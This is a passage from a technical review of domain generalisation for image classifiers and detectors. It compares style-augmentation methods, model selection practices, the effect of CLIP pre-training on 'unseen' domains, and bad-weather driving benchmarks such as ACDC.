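A channel's statistics also depend on what is in the picture. In *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Almouradi and Aptoula (2026) study aerial images with several labels each, such as ship, water and pavement. They object that MixStyle and similar methods treat the whole image as having one style.

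In a simplified example, a channel has the value 2 over water and 8 over roofs, and each covers half the image, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. In a second image, the values are 4 over water and 8 over roofs, and water covers three quarters of the area, so the mean is still 5 but the standard deviation is 1.73. Matching the first image's statistics to the second's changes its roof value from 8 to 6.7 because water covers more of the second image, even though roofs have the same value in both.

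Almouradi and Aptoula therefore compute separate statistics for each label $\ell$. An attention map $\bar A_\ell$, whose weights sum to 1, marks where the label applies, and the mean of channel $c$ of the feature map $F$ becomes

$$\mu_{\ell,c}=\sum_{h,w}\bar A_{\ell}(h,w)\,F_c(h,w).$$

Their method mixes these statistics only with those of a same-label image from another domain, and draws a new mixing weight for each label. In the example, full replacement would change water to 4 and leave roofs at 8.

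They trained on two of three aerial image collections and tested on the third, repeating this so that each collection was the test set once. They scored models by mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that have a label above images that lack it. The average was 66.5% for ERM, 70.2% for the best method that used whole-image statistics and 71.5% for the best version of their own method. Whole-image statistics thus provided 3.7 points of the 5.0-point gain over ERM, even though they mix regions that have little in common.

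In the last layers, the statistics can carry nearly all the class information. A ResNet averages each channel of its final feature map and passes only these means to the classifier. The score of class $k$ is

$$s_k=\sum_c w_{k,c}\,\mu_c+b_k,$$

with learned weights $w$ and $b$. If a method replaces the means of a dog image with those of a horse image at this point, the scores are exactly those of the horse, but the label is still "dog". When Zhou and colleagues examined where to apply MixStyle, they found that statistics after the first three groups of blocks cluster by domain, while those after the fourth correlate strongly with class.

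Many methods therefore change only early layers. One is *WildNet* (2022), a segmentation method that gives source features the styles of outside images. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) changes only the first layer. *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* acknowledges that the best depth for a new task is still uncertain. When Kim and Han applied RASP only before the last group of blocks, accuracy on PACS sketches was about the same as with ERM (68.2% against 68.4%), but accuracy on art rose from 75.1% to 80.1%.

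ABRA, a recent method for classifying microscope images of cells by the genetic treatment they received, works best at the deepest position (Tong, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*). It searches over the statistics of a whole batch of images from one culture plate and applies the same multiplier and shift to all of them. Within each channel, this preserves the differences between images up to a common factor, whereas MixStyle overwrites part of each image's own mean. This can't fully explain ABRA's result, because AdvBN also shares its changes across a batch and did worst at its deepest position.

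Feature statistics from early layers can also contain information about the label, depending on the task. Cityscapes has one class for traffic lights of every colour, so tinting a street image leaves its labels correct. But if the task is to tell red lights from green ones in close-ups, the mean of the red channel almost determines the label. Tissue stains present the same difficulty. Stain strength varies between laboratories, which is a nuisance for a classifier that relies on cell shape, but in tests where a dye marks a particular protein, the amount of colour is what the test measures.

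### Safeguards for the label

Searching for harmful feature statistics raises the risk of wrong labels, because an image that no longer matches its label increases the loss just as a difficult style does, and the loss alone cannot distinguish the two. Tong and colleagues compared methods on RxRx1-WILDS, a public collection of cell images. ERM identified 28.7% of treatments correctly in new experiments. Random variation with DSU raised this to 32.9%, while the unbounded adversarial search of ASA lowered it to 21.2%. Varying the statistics was evidently not harmful in itself, and Tong and colleagues blame poorly controlled perturbations for ASA's result. However, they were testing a competitor to their own method on one dataset, and ASA did slightly better than ERM on the original six-channel version of the images.

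Bounds are the most direct way to limit damage. The stopping rule in RASP added 1.6 points on Office-Home, and step size also matters. When Kim and Han raised the step size from 1/255 to 3/255, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 58.2% on clip art but fell from 75.9% to 74.0% on product pictures and from 84.2% to 83.3% on held-out source images. However, the stopping rule relies on the network's confidence, which may stay high after the label has become wrong or drop while the label is still right.

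Consistency losses penalise a network for changing its prediction when the style changes. ABRA uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class probabilities $P$ for the original features and $Q$ for the changed ones,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

For two classes with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) before the change and (0.5, 0.5) after it, the penalty is about 0.10. ABRA also has a loss that requires a margin between the features of different classes. It reached 32.3% on RxRx1-WILDS with cross-entropy alone, 37.0% with the margin loss added, and 39.6% with both the margin loss and the penalty. However, a margin may improve the recognition of similar classes even without any perturbation, and the ablation does not separate that effect from protection of the label.

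A consistency loss is appropriate only when the change to an image leaves the correct label the same. If restyling turns a red traffic light green, the loss trains the network to give both images the same answer, and so to ignore colour.

The feature mixing in RASP added only one point on PACS. Mixing whole features, as is usual, or styles alone added 0.2 points, so most of the gain came from mixing only the normalised features and keeping the harmful style. *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021) argues that AdaIN can remove features needed to distinguish classes, and therefore restyles only the low-frequency part of a feature map, which varies smoothly across the image. This preserves edges and fine structure, but would not protect the colour of a traffic light, because a uniformly red lamp is a smooth region.

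The label-matched mixing of Almouradi and Aptoula comes closest to protecting the label itself. If a red light takes its statistics only from other red lights, its new colour is one that a red light can have. To guard against errors in the attention maps, one version of the method uses a map only if the network currently predicts that label correctly, and otherwise uses whole-image statistics. Label matching protects a distinction only if the labels are fine enough to make it, and the method needs several source domains.

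### Label frequencies and backgrounds

Style augmentation keeps every label, so it also keeps the class frequencies of the source. The right prediction can change with these frequencies even if the images within each class look the same in the source and the target. Suppose 10% of slides show a tumour at the source hospital and 30% do at the target hospital. A slide with a tumour probability of 50% at the source should then get 79% at the target. Changing colour or contrast during training does not correct for this.

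Real domains often differ both in label frequencies and in the appearance of each class. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, call this a compound shift. They bound the average loss on a target $T$ by the average loss on the sources $S$ plus two terms:

$$R_T\;\le\;R_S+\sum_c\big|\pi_T(c)-\pi_S(c)\big|\,R_{S,c}+K\sum_c\pi_T(c)\,W_1\big(P_{T,c},P_{S,c}\big).$$

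Here $\pi(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$ and $R_{S,c}$ is the source loss on that class. $W_1$ is a Wasserstein distance between the class's features in the two domains, and $K$ is the most the loss can change per unit of distance.

In the hospital example, suppose the loss is 0.8 on tumours and 0.2 on healthy slides, and appearance does not change. The source average is 0.26 and the true target average is 0.38. The bound gives $0.26+0.2\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.46$, which is somewhat pessimistic but usable. The guarantee of Volpi and colleagues does not cover this case.

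Yeom and colleagues then replace the Wasserstein term with a loss that can be computed during training, but this step provides no real guarantee, because the new bound adds the diameter of the feature space, which the Wasserstein term cannot exceed. Their experiments on VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections, give better support. The loss correlated with the drop in performance on the held-out collection ($r=0.69$).

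Their method, RC-Align, uses this loss to pull each image's features towards the average for its class in other domains. It also makes trial updates on some source domains and tests them on another, much as M-ADA does with generated domains. On VLCS, ERM scored 77.5%, trial updates alone 77.2%, the alignment loss alone 79.6% and the full method 81.0%.

RC-Align also outperformed ERM on versions of five benchmarks in which the common and rare classes differ between domains. On the version with wildlife photographs, RC-Align scored 83.9% and ERM scored 75.3%. But these tests probably use domains that were also in training, since ERM scores 97.1% on the altered PACS and only 85.5% on PACS with whole domains held out. The results are therefore evidence about handling uneven class frequencies more than about handling unseen domains.

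Correlations between background and label also cause failures. TerraIncognita has photographs of animals from four fixed cameras. Suppose one camera mostly records coyotes and always has the same rock in view. A network can learn to predict "coyote" from the rock, which fails at a camera where the rock is absent or where other animals pass it. Restyling changes the rock's colour but leaves it in place, so the correlation is as strong in the restyled images as in the originals.

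This also limits how well style changes can test reliability. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* treats a prediction as more likely to be correct if it stays the same across several styles. A prediction based on the rock could easily pass this test.

On held-out cameras, Yeom and colleagues report 44.0% for MixStyle, 46.1% for ERM and 52.6% for RC-Align. These results are only weak evidence for the argument about backgrounds, because the cameras also differ in lighting and viewpoint, and SagNet, which also reduces reliance on style, scores higher than ERM at 48.6%. The MixStyle results are also uncertain, since Yeom and colleagues report 60.4% for it on Office-Home, whereas Kim and Han report 70.2% for the same dataset and type of network.

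Aligning the features of each class across source domains can weaken a background cue if the cue differs between those domains. For example, the model must give similar features to coyotes photographed beside a particular rock and coyotes photographed elsewhere. This does not work with a single source domain, because there is no other domain to compare, or when every source shares the misleading background.

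### Whether partial overlap is enough

Defenders of style augmentation can reply that training need not reproduce the target domain. It may be enough for the uncertainty set to overlap with real shifts and make the network rely less on cues those shifts disturb. Fan and colleagues support this with measurements showing that the statistics of foggy images scatter around those of clear ones, so perturbing the clear statistics produces some of the values found in fog.

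The fog equation supports the reply more strongly than the table above might suggest. At any one distance, fog multiplies brightness by a constant and adds another, which is a style change. A filter in an early layer covers only a few pixels, and most patches of that size show things at roughly one distance. Training with many multipliers and shifts can therefore prepare these filters for fog, even if no whole restyled image looks like a foggy street. This plausibly explains why MixStyle improved detection in simulated fog. The aerial results also show that a crude description of style can provide most of the benefit.

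The reply is much weaker for shifts that don't change feature statistics. Restyling images adds no new viewpoints and doesn't break the link between animal and background, so any gain on these shifts must be indirect. Overlap also has to include the cues the task depends on. A network may become robust to every tint in the set and still miss distant cars hidden by fog.

Enlarging the set until it is certain to overlap with the target does not solve the problem either. Cheng and colleagues cite a proof that worst-case training over too flexible a set can produce the best classifier for the source distribution, which ERM already aims for. They also note that worst-case methods have brought limited practical gains in domain generalisation, though they use one themselves. A useful set has to contain the likely changes and leave out most others, which requires some knowledge of the target.

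*OSSA* (2024), a domain adaptation method, estimates the target domain's channel statistics from a single image and perturbs the source features around them. A developer could use the same measurement to check whether the target's statistics lie within the range used in training. The check would detect a change in brightness or contrast, but it could easily miss a new viewpoint or a misleading background.

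## Controlled comparisons with simpler training and the effect of pre-training

Searching for harmful feature statistics slows training, so it is worthwhile only if it beats faster methods that vary the statistics at random or remove them by normalisation. A large gain over ERM does not show this, because the faster methods also beat ERM.

### AdvStyle and ASA against cheaper methods

With a ResNet-50 trained on GTAV, Zhong and colleagues report an average of 37.39 mIoU across three datasets of real street scenes for AdvStyle, and 37.37 for instance selective whitening, which involves no adversarial search. The averages are nearly equal, but AdvStyle was 3.0 points better on Cityscapes and whitening was 3.3 points better on Mapillary.

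The tie does not extend to other networks. The table gives the same average for MobileNetV2, a small network, and for two sizes of ResNet:

| Method | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.0 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| IBN-Net | 28.3 | 34.6 | 36.1 |
| Selective whitening | 30.5 | 37.4 | 35.4 |
| AdvStyle | 32.1 | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| Whitening and AdvStyle | 32.4 | 40.0 | 41.9 |

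AdvStyle also did better than whitening when the source was SYNTHIA instead of GTAV, raising the average of a ResNet-101 from 28.3 to 32.3, while whitening raised it only to 28.5. On both ResNets, combining the two methods clearly beats using either alone. One likely reason is that AdvStyle doesn't change the correlations between colour channels, so whitening can still remove them.

Randomly interpolating the colour statistics, as MixStyle does, gains 7.2 points over ordinary training, compared with 10.0 for AdvStyle, so AdvStyle's search accounts for at most 2.8 points. All these runs also used standard colour jittering and blur. Without them, the score from ordinary training fell to 22.9, while AdvStyle still reached 35.3, so AdvStyle does much more than replace ordinary colour changes.

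In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that ASA raises the score on PACS with a single source domain from 61.2% to 67.1%. The 61.2% baseline is EFDMix, a random method that mixes the whole distribution of a channel's values, not just the mean and standard deviation. DSU, the random method that ASA modifies, scored 57.3%.

About three quarters of the lead over EFDMix comes from one of the four source domains:

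| Training domain | DSU | EFDMix | ASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 71.4 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| Cartoon | 76.9 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Photo | 42.8 | 48.0 | 50.3 |
| Sketch | 38.2 | 44.2 | 61.8 |

Without the networks trained on sketches, ASA averages 68.8% and EFDMix 66.9%. The large gain on sketches depends on the network. With VGG16, an older design, ordinary training on sketches already reached 47.5%. On that network, ASA led EFDMix by only 2.3 points when trained on sketches and by 2.1 points overall.

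Zhang and colleagues also tested a task without drawings, which was to find the same person in pictures from different surveillance cameras. They trained on one of two collections, Market1501 and Duke, and tested on the other. In one direction, mean average precision rose from 27.9 to 31.0 with DSU and to 33.2 with ASA. In the other, it rose from 25.0 to 29.3 with DSU and to 32.0 with ASA. ASA's search again scored two to three points higher than DSU's random variation.

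Part of ASA's advantage over DSU may come from the size of the changes, since learning only their overall size gave 4.3 of the 9.8 points gained on PACS. A developer might get some of that gain by making DSU's changes larger. Choosing which channels to vary is harder to do by hand, since a network has thousands of them.

The inventors of the methods produced all of these figures. Competitors report less favourable results. Kim and Han found AdvStyle only half a point above ERM on PACS with three source domains, and Tong and colleagues found ASA well below ERM on cell images. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than a rival's, so the true advantage probably lies between the inventors' results and the competitors'.

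### Choosing a model without seeing the target

Choosing the final model on target images can also change scores by about two or three points. Training saves many versions of a network, called checkpoints, and their scores on a new domain can vary considerably. Zhong and colleagues combined AdvStyle with whitening on a ResNet-101 and scored 41.9 mIoU with the last checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoint for each target raised this to 44.7 without any change to the training method. That gain of 2.8 points equals AdvStyle's lead over interpolation.

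This choice breaks the rules of domain generalisation and also inflates scores, because it selects for lucky results. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary independently around 40 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the highest score will be about 42.8 on average. Methods with many settings benefit most, because each extra setting gives another chance of a lucky result.

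Zhong and colleagues argue for using the last checkpoint, since labelled target images are usually unavailable. But they had to compare their method with DRPC and FSDR, whose published scores used the best checkpoint for each target and whose training used extra ImageNet images. When a table mixes last-checkpoint and best-checkpoint scores, a method can rank higher because of how its checkpoint was chosen.

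Another permissible rule is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on source images held back from training. This favours models that fit the source closely, which may not be the ones that do best on a distant target. With several sources, a developer can instead hold back a whole source domain and choose the model that does best on it, but this leaves fewer domains for training.

In image classification, the usual test is DomainBed, introduced by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in 2020. It combines datasets such as PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, leaves out one domain at a time and averages the results. The central finding was that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is hard to beat. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that it matched or outperformed all eight domain generalisation algorithms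 compared. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) add in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that ERM was easier to tune. Earlier claims of progress had therefore rested partly on weak baselines.

Teterwak and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much stronger starting point, an openly available version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images. Averaged over the five datasets, ERM scored 65.5% and CORAL, which makes feature correlations match across source domains, scored 65.0%. So the older result still held for this classic method. Several newer methods did much better:

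- SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of training, scored 72.2%.
- MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to those of the original CLIP, scored 75.0%.
- CLIPood, which also averages its weights with those of the original CLIP, scored 78.1%.

The original CLIP, with no training on the source domains, scored 71.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore lowered the score by six points, and much of the successful methods' lead over ERM comes from preventing this loss. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors recommended and did not search for better ones, so tuning might bring ERM closer to the successful methods.

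Researchers who propose newer methods largely accept that ERM is a strong baseline. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, object that it ignores the differences between source domains. Their method fine-tunes only a small share of the weights, those whose gradients are large and similar in every source domain. Suppose one weight has gradients of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.02 in three domains and another has 0.3, 0.25 and 0.28. The first has the larger average, but changing it helps only one domain, so the method would prefer the second. They report that the method outperforms earlier ones on DomainBed. They again credit the preservation of pre-trained weights, since some may already suit the target domain and training on the source domains can spoil them.

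### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, even if nothing in its training aimed at robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore separate the two effects. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. They fit a curve $\beta$ to many ordinary models, which predicts the second accuracy from the first. The effective robustness of a model is

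$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

The curve is a straight line after both accuracies pass through the logit function, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

Effective robustness alone can mislead, because a method may raise it by lowering ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model $f$ into $f'$:

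$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Suppose an ordinary model scores 76% on the standard test and 64% on the shifted one, exactly as the curve predicts, and a robustness method changes these scores to 70% and 60%. If the curve predicts 57% on the shifted test for a model with 70% on the standard one, the method's effective robustness is +3 points. Its relative robustness is −4 points, because accuracy on the shifted test fell from 64% to 60%, so the original model is still the better choice for shifted images. A method is useful only if both measures are positive.

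Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with an explicit robustness intervention and 30 trained on far more data. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. The artificial shifts included 38 kinds of corruption, repainted images and pixel-level attacks.

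Standard accuracy closely predicted accuracy under natural shift. A line fitted to ordinary models explained practically all the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most of the robustness methods fell close to the same line. The main exceptions were models trained on more data, and their gains were small. The best of them on ImageNetV2, trained on 300 million additional images, reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

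The amount of training data alone did not explain the exceptions. Taori and colleagues trained some models on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, and others on fewer classes. Accuracy fell in both experiments, but effective robustness stayed the same. Larger datasets may help because their images are more diverse, but the amount of data might also have an effect that appears only above ImageNet's size.

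Gains on artificial corruptions were a poor predictor of gains on natural shifts. Among models without ordinary training, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, explaining about 6% of the variation. For robustness to pixel-level attacks, the correlation was −0.05. AdvBN's four-point improvement on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that it would help with new photographs. Robustness to individual corruptions, especially brightness and blur, was a somewhat better predictor, but training on these corruptions did not produce substantial effective robustness.

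Pixel-level adversarial training did help with small changes between neighbouring video frames, tested by giving a model credit only if it recognises the object in every frame around a chosen one. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another, which makes sense because successive frames differ by small changes that resemble those in training. But for ResNet-50 the average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so although the adversarially trained models were steadier from frame to frame, ordinary models still got more of the difficult frames right.

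Style changes are a more important exception for the methods in this field. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and also improved shifted accuracy by 5.7 points. The pessimistic results for new photographs therefore do not carry over to renditions, where changing the appearance of training images can help substantially. The study tested no methods designed specifically for domain generalisation, so it provides no direct evidence about MixStyle or ASA.

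### Pre-training that already covers the target

Models trained on images and text from the web soon departed from the earlier linear trend between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) counted a classifier as robust if it had at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of its accuracy under shift. Only three models met both criteria for natural shifts, which here included sketches. ALIGN kept 98% of its accuracy, BASIC 97% and the largest CLIP model tested 94%. All three were trained to match images with captions, using at least 400 million pairs. None of the models tested on artificial shifts met the criteria, and CLIP kept only 68% of its accuracy on these shifts.

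These results might mean that CLIP learns concepts general enough to recognise a dog in any style, or only that it has seen many drawings of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing the drawings from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 images from the standard test sets by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to sort a collection of 200 million web images. By a strict standard, at least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions.

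The team kept 57 million images that the classifier confidently judged to be natural and trained a CLIP model on them from scratch. For comparison, they replaced 13 million of these with renditions and trained a second model on the same total number. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs with drawings. The figures are average accuracies on the cleaned sets:

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
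|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 57 million drawn at random from the web | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Including renditions in the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed it on photographs. The number of images and the training method were the same, so most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings comes from having seen drawings. The effect may be larger than the table shows, because the classifier's precision of 98% on validation images would leave about a million images of other kinds among the 57 million.

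An earlier study by the same group reached a more favourable conclusion about CLIP. It removed web images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. But this left more than ten million renditions in the training set, so domains such as sketches were still not unseen.

The experiment does not explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered web data. Natural images also helped a little with drawings, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used one fairly small network and at most 57 million images. The relative loss from removing renditions was stable from 4 million images upwards, which suggests but does not prove that the result holds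 for larger collections.

### Images that pre-training did not learn well

Even if similar images occur in the pre-training data, a model may not have learned to connect them with the right words. Teterwak and colleagues measure this connection for each target image before any fine-tuning. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's features $f_I(I)$ for the image $I$ and its features $f_T(T)$ for a phrase $T$ that names the correct class:

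$$\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

They discarded images that scored below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the object's name was often written in the picture. They called the remaining images well aligned if they scored above 0.21 and poorly aligned otherwise. They trained each method on complete source domains and split only the test images.

The table shows accuracy on Office-Home, on TerraIncognita and averaged over all five datasets. The figure before each slash is for well-aligned images, and the figure after it is for poorly aligned ones. MPA, like SWAD, averages weights during training.

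| Model | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 88.9 / 48.1 | 36.8 / 4.5 | 79.0 / 48.1 |
| ERM | 78.1 / 42.9 | 42.0 / 16.5 | 71.1 / 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 90.9 / 63.9 | 63.5 / 19.9 | 84.7 / 57.1 |
| MIRO with MPA | 90.7 / 60.0 | 62.6 / 24.9 | 84.1 / 57.2 |
| Trained on the target as well | 88.5 / 61.9 | 93.4 / 83.2 | 91.0 / 75.8 |

On Office-Home, the accuracy of MIRO with MPA fell from 90.7% on well-aligned images to 60.0% on poorly aligned ones. A model trained on the target domain reached only 61.9% on the same poorly aligned images, so many of them must be hard for reasons other than a failure to generalise. For example, Teterwak and colleagues found that these images often show the labelled object small in a busy scene.

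TerraIncognita gives stronger evidence because training on the target raised accuracy on poorly aligned images from 24.9% to 83.2%, so those images contain enough information to identify the animals. Across all five datasets, MIRO with MPA came within 7 points of the target-trained model on well-aligned images but was almost 19 points behind on the rest.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude from this that current methods mainly exploit pre-trained features and learn few new ones that generalise. The first claim is well supported, but the second is somewhat too strong. MIRO with MPA improved on the original CLIP by 9 points on poorly aligned images and by only 5 on well-aligned ones, so the network did learn something useful about the poorly aligned images from fine-tuning, though far less than it would have from training on the target.

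The split is also partly circular. CLIP is likely to misclassify an image that it connects only weakly with the correct label, and the team chose the threshold of 0.21 after seeing where accuracy began to rise. The informative result is that the weakness on these images persists after fine-tuning. Resemblance to pre-training images predicted final accuracy less well than the strength of the connection between image and label. A target image with a close visual match on the web could still be difficult if CLIP had not learned the right name for it.

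### Harder tests for CLIP

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), Son, Zhao and colleagues looked for tests that differ more from a web-trained model's training data. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored by its distance from ImageNet. The further a dataset was from ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76. On the most remote datasets, every method that updated the whole network, including the team's own CLIP-DCA, did worse than the original CLIP. Methods that trained only a few added parameters did best there, with improvements of one or two points.

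However, much of this distance reflects differences between the classes. The score averages a measure based on images and one based on class names. The image measure alone had a correlation of only −0.10 with the results, while the class-name measure had −0.61. The experiment therefore tests transfer to new classes at least as much as transfer to a new appearance, whereas domain generalisation normally keeps the classes the same.

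In a second experiment, Son and colleagues tried to make CLIP forget a group of domains. They trained it until a classifier could no longer distinguish the features of DomainNet images from those of random noise, while also training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general knowledge. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and on clip art from 64.3% to 53.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the procedure did some general damage.

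After this treatment and fine-tuning on ImageNet, MIRO scored 33.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 52.7% for the treated CLIP before fine-tuning. MIRO had been one of the better methods on DomainBed. It keeps features close to their starting point, which evidently helps less when the starting network lacks knowledge of the target. But the result may also reflect damage from the treatment, because MIRO would preserve defects in the network's features.

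CLIP-DCA scored 62.2% in the same test. It trains one output to describe an image's style and penalises correlations between this output and the features used for classification. To supply varied styles, Son and colleagues generated 4,096 images in 512 styles with Stable Diffusion 3. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.6% without the 595,000 captioned images that CLIP-DCA reused during fine-tuning, and 57.5% with them, so about half of CLIP-DCA's 9.6-point advantage came from the extra data.

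### What "unseen" refers to

Even the older experiments did not keep target domains entirely out of training. Most of the ResNets in this literature start from ImageNet weights, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, about 5,000, are renditions. A ResNet fine-tuned on PACS photographs has therefore usually been trained on some drawings before it is tested on sketches. Networks trained on web data have millions of renditions in their training sets, and a method that generates its training styles with an image model indirectly uses that model's training data too.

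In most current papers, then, an "unseen" domain is one that is absent from the task's training data, but not necessarily from the pre-training data. This hardly matters to someone who just needs a clip art classifier, because a backbone that already handles clip art well is a good choice regardless of why it does. It matters when the same score is used to predict performance on a domain that is rare on the web, because a high DomainBed average may reflect pre-training knowledge that does not apply there. Comparing two methods on the same backbone is still informative, but it may show only which method better preserves what the backbone learned in pre-training.

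## Driving perception in new cities, bad weather and darkness

Scores that depend on pre-training may not carry over to conditions that are rare on the web, including several that occur in driving. Li and colleagues note that the image collections used to pre-train backbones such as DINOv3 contain far fewer scenes in bad weather than in good. Most research on street scenes uses two tests. In the synthetic-to-real test, a network trains on rendered frames, usually the 24,966 labelled ones from GTAV, then segments photographs of real streets. In the clear-to-adverse test, it trains on Cityscapes, then segments images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness.

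The clear-to-adverse test is closer to the problem a carmaker faces, since images of clear days are plentiful while images of bad weather are hard to collect and label. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues criticised domain adaptation research for relying on the synthetic test and largely overlooking this one. They built the ACDC dataset for clear-to-adverse testing.

### How ACDC was built

Sakaridis and colleagues drove through Switzerland for several days with a GoPro camera, mostly in towns. Each recording shows only one adverse condition, so the fog footage comes from daytime drives without rain or snow. The team kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. They also drove every route in clear weather and used GPS to match each frame to a clear one from almost the same spot.

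The annotators labelled each image in two rounds. In the first round, they saw only the bad-weather image and left a pixel blank unless they were certain of its class. In the second, they used the clear photograph and the video to fill in blanks and correct mistakes. Pixels whose label changed between the rounds form a mask of "invalid" regions, which the annotators could not identify from the image alone. These pixels count towards the ordinary mIoU score, but a network can only infer their class from the surroundings, so even an ideal network would probably score below 100.

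Each condition has 400 training images, 100 for validation (106 at night) and 500 for testing, and the three sets come from separate places. The organisers withhold the test labels, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test set.

ACDC does not fully isolate the effect of weather, because the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. Part of the performance drop in rain may therefore come from the glass. ACDC is also limited because real conditions can occur together. The ACG collection, which *BTSeg* (2023) uses for testing, includes combinations such as rain at night. It has 121 images with fog, 225 with rain, 276 with snow and 300 taken at night.

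BDD100K, another common target dataset, provides little evidence about performance in darkness. Only 345 of its segmentation images, about 3%, show night scenes, and Sakaridis and colleagues found severe errors in its labels for adverse conditions. A good BDD100K score mainly shows that a network works in other cities and with other cameras.

Simulated weather avoids the labelling problem. Besides Foggy Cityscapes, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists RainCityscapes, which adds rain to the same clear images. Much of the evidence on object detection comes from images with simulated weather.

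### Detecting objects in fog and at night

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. In the scores below, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area of their union. Average precision measures how well the detector finds the objects without adding false boxes.

The detector that Fan and colleagues trained on Cityscapes did badly in simulated fog. Their remedy, Normalization Perturbation (NP), multiplies the mean and standard deviation of each channel by random numbers during training. With $\mu$ as the channel's mean for one image, it computes

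$$y=\alpha\,(x-\mu)+\beta\,\mu=\alpha x+(\beta-\alpha)\,\mu,\qquad \alpha,\beta\sim\mathcal{N}(1,\,0.75).$$

NP's formula has the same form as AdvBN's, but NP draws the multipliers at random for every image and channel instead of searching for them. For example, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1.2$ change channel values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, which raises the mean from 5 to 6 and halves the contrast. If 0.75 is the standard deviation, about 9% of the draws of $\alpha$ are negative and invert the channel's pattern.

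Unlike MixStyle and DSU, NP can greatly change a statistic that hardly varies in the source data. For example, if a channel's mean is close to 5 in every daytime image, NP still perturbs it with a standard deviation of 3.75.

Fan and colleagues applied NP after each of the first two stages of a ResNet-50, with probability one half, and kept the weights of those stages at their ImageNet values. The later layers therefore had to learn to tolerate the altered statistics. All the detectors in this table trained on clear Cityscapes images alone:

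| Training | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| MixStyle | 57.7 | 30.1 | 26.5 |
| Colour changes and blur | 57.2 | 35.5 | 30.5 |
| NP | 58.7 | 44.0 | 30.1 |
| NP with colour changes and blur | 57.6 | 45.2 | 32.6 |

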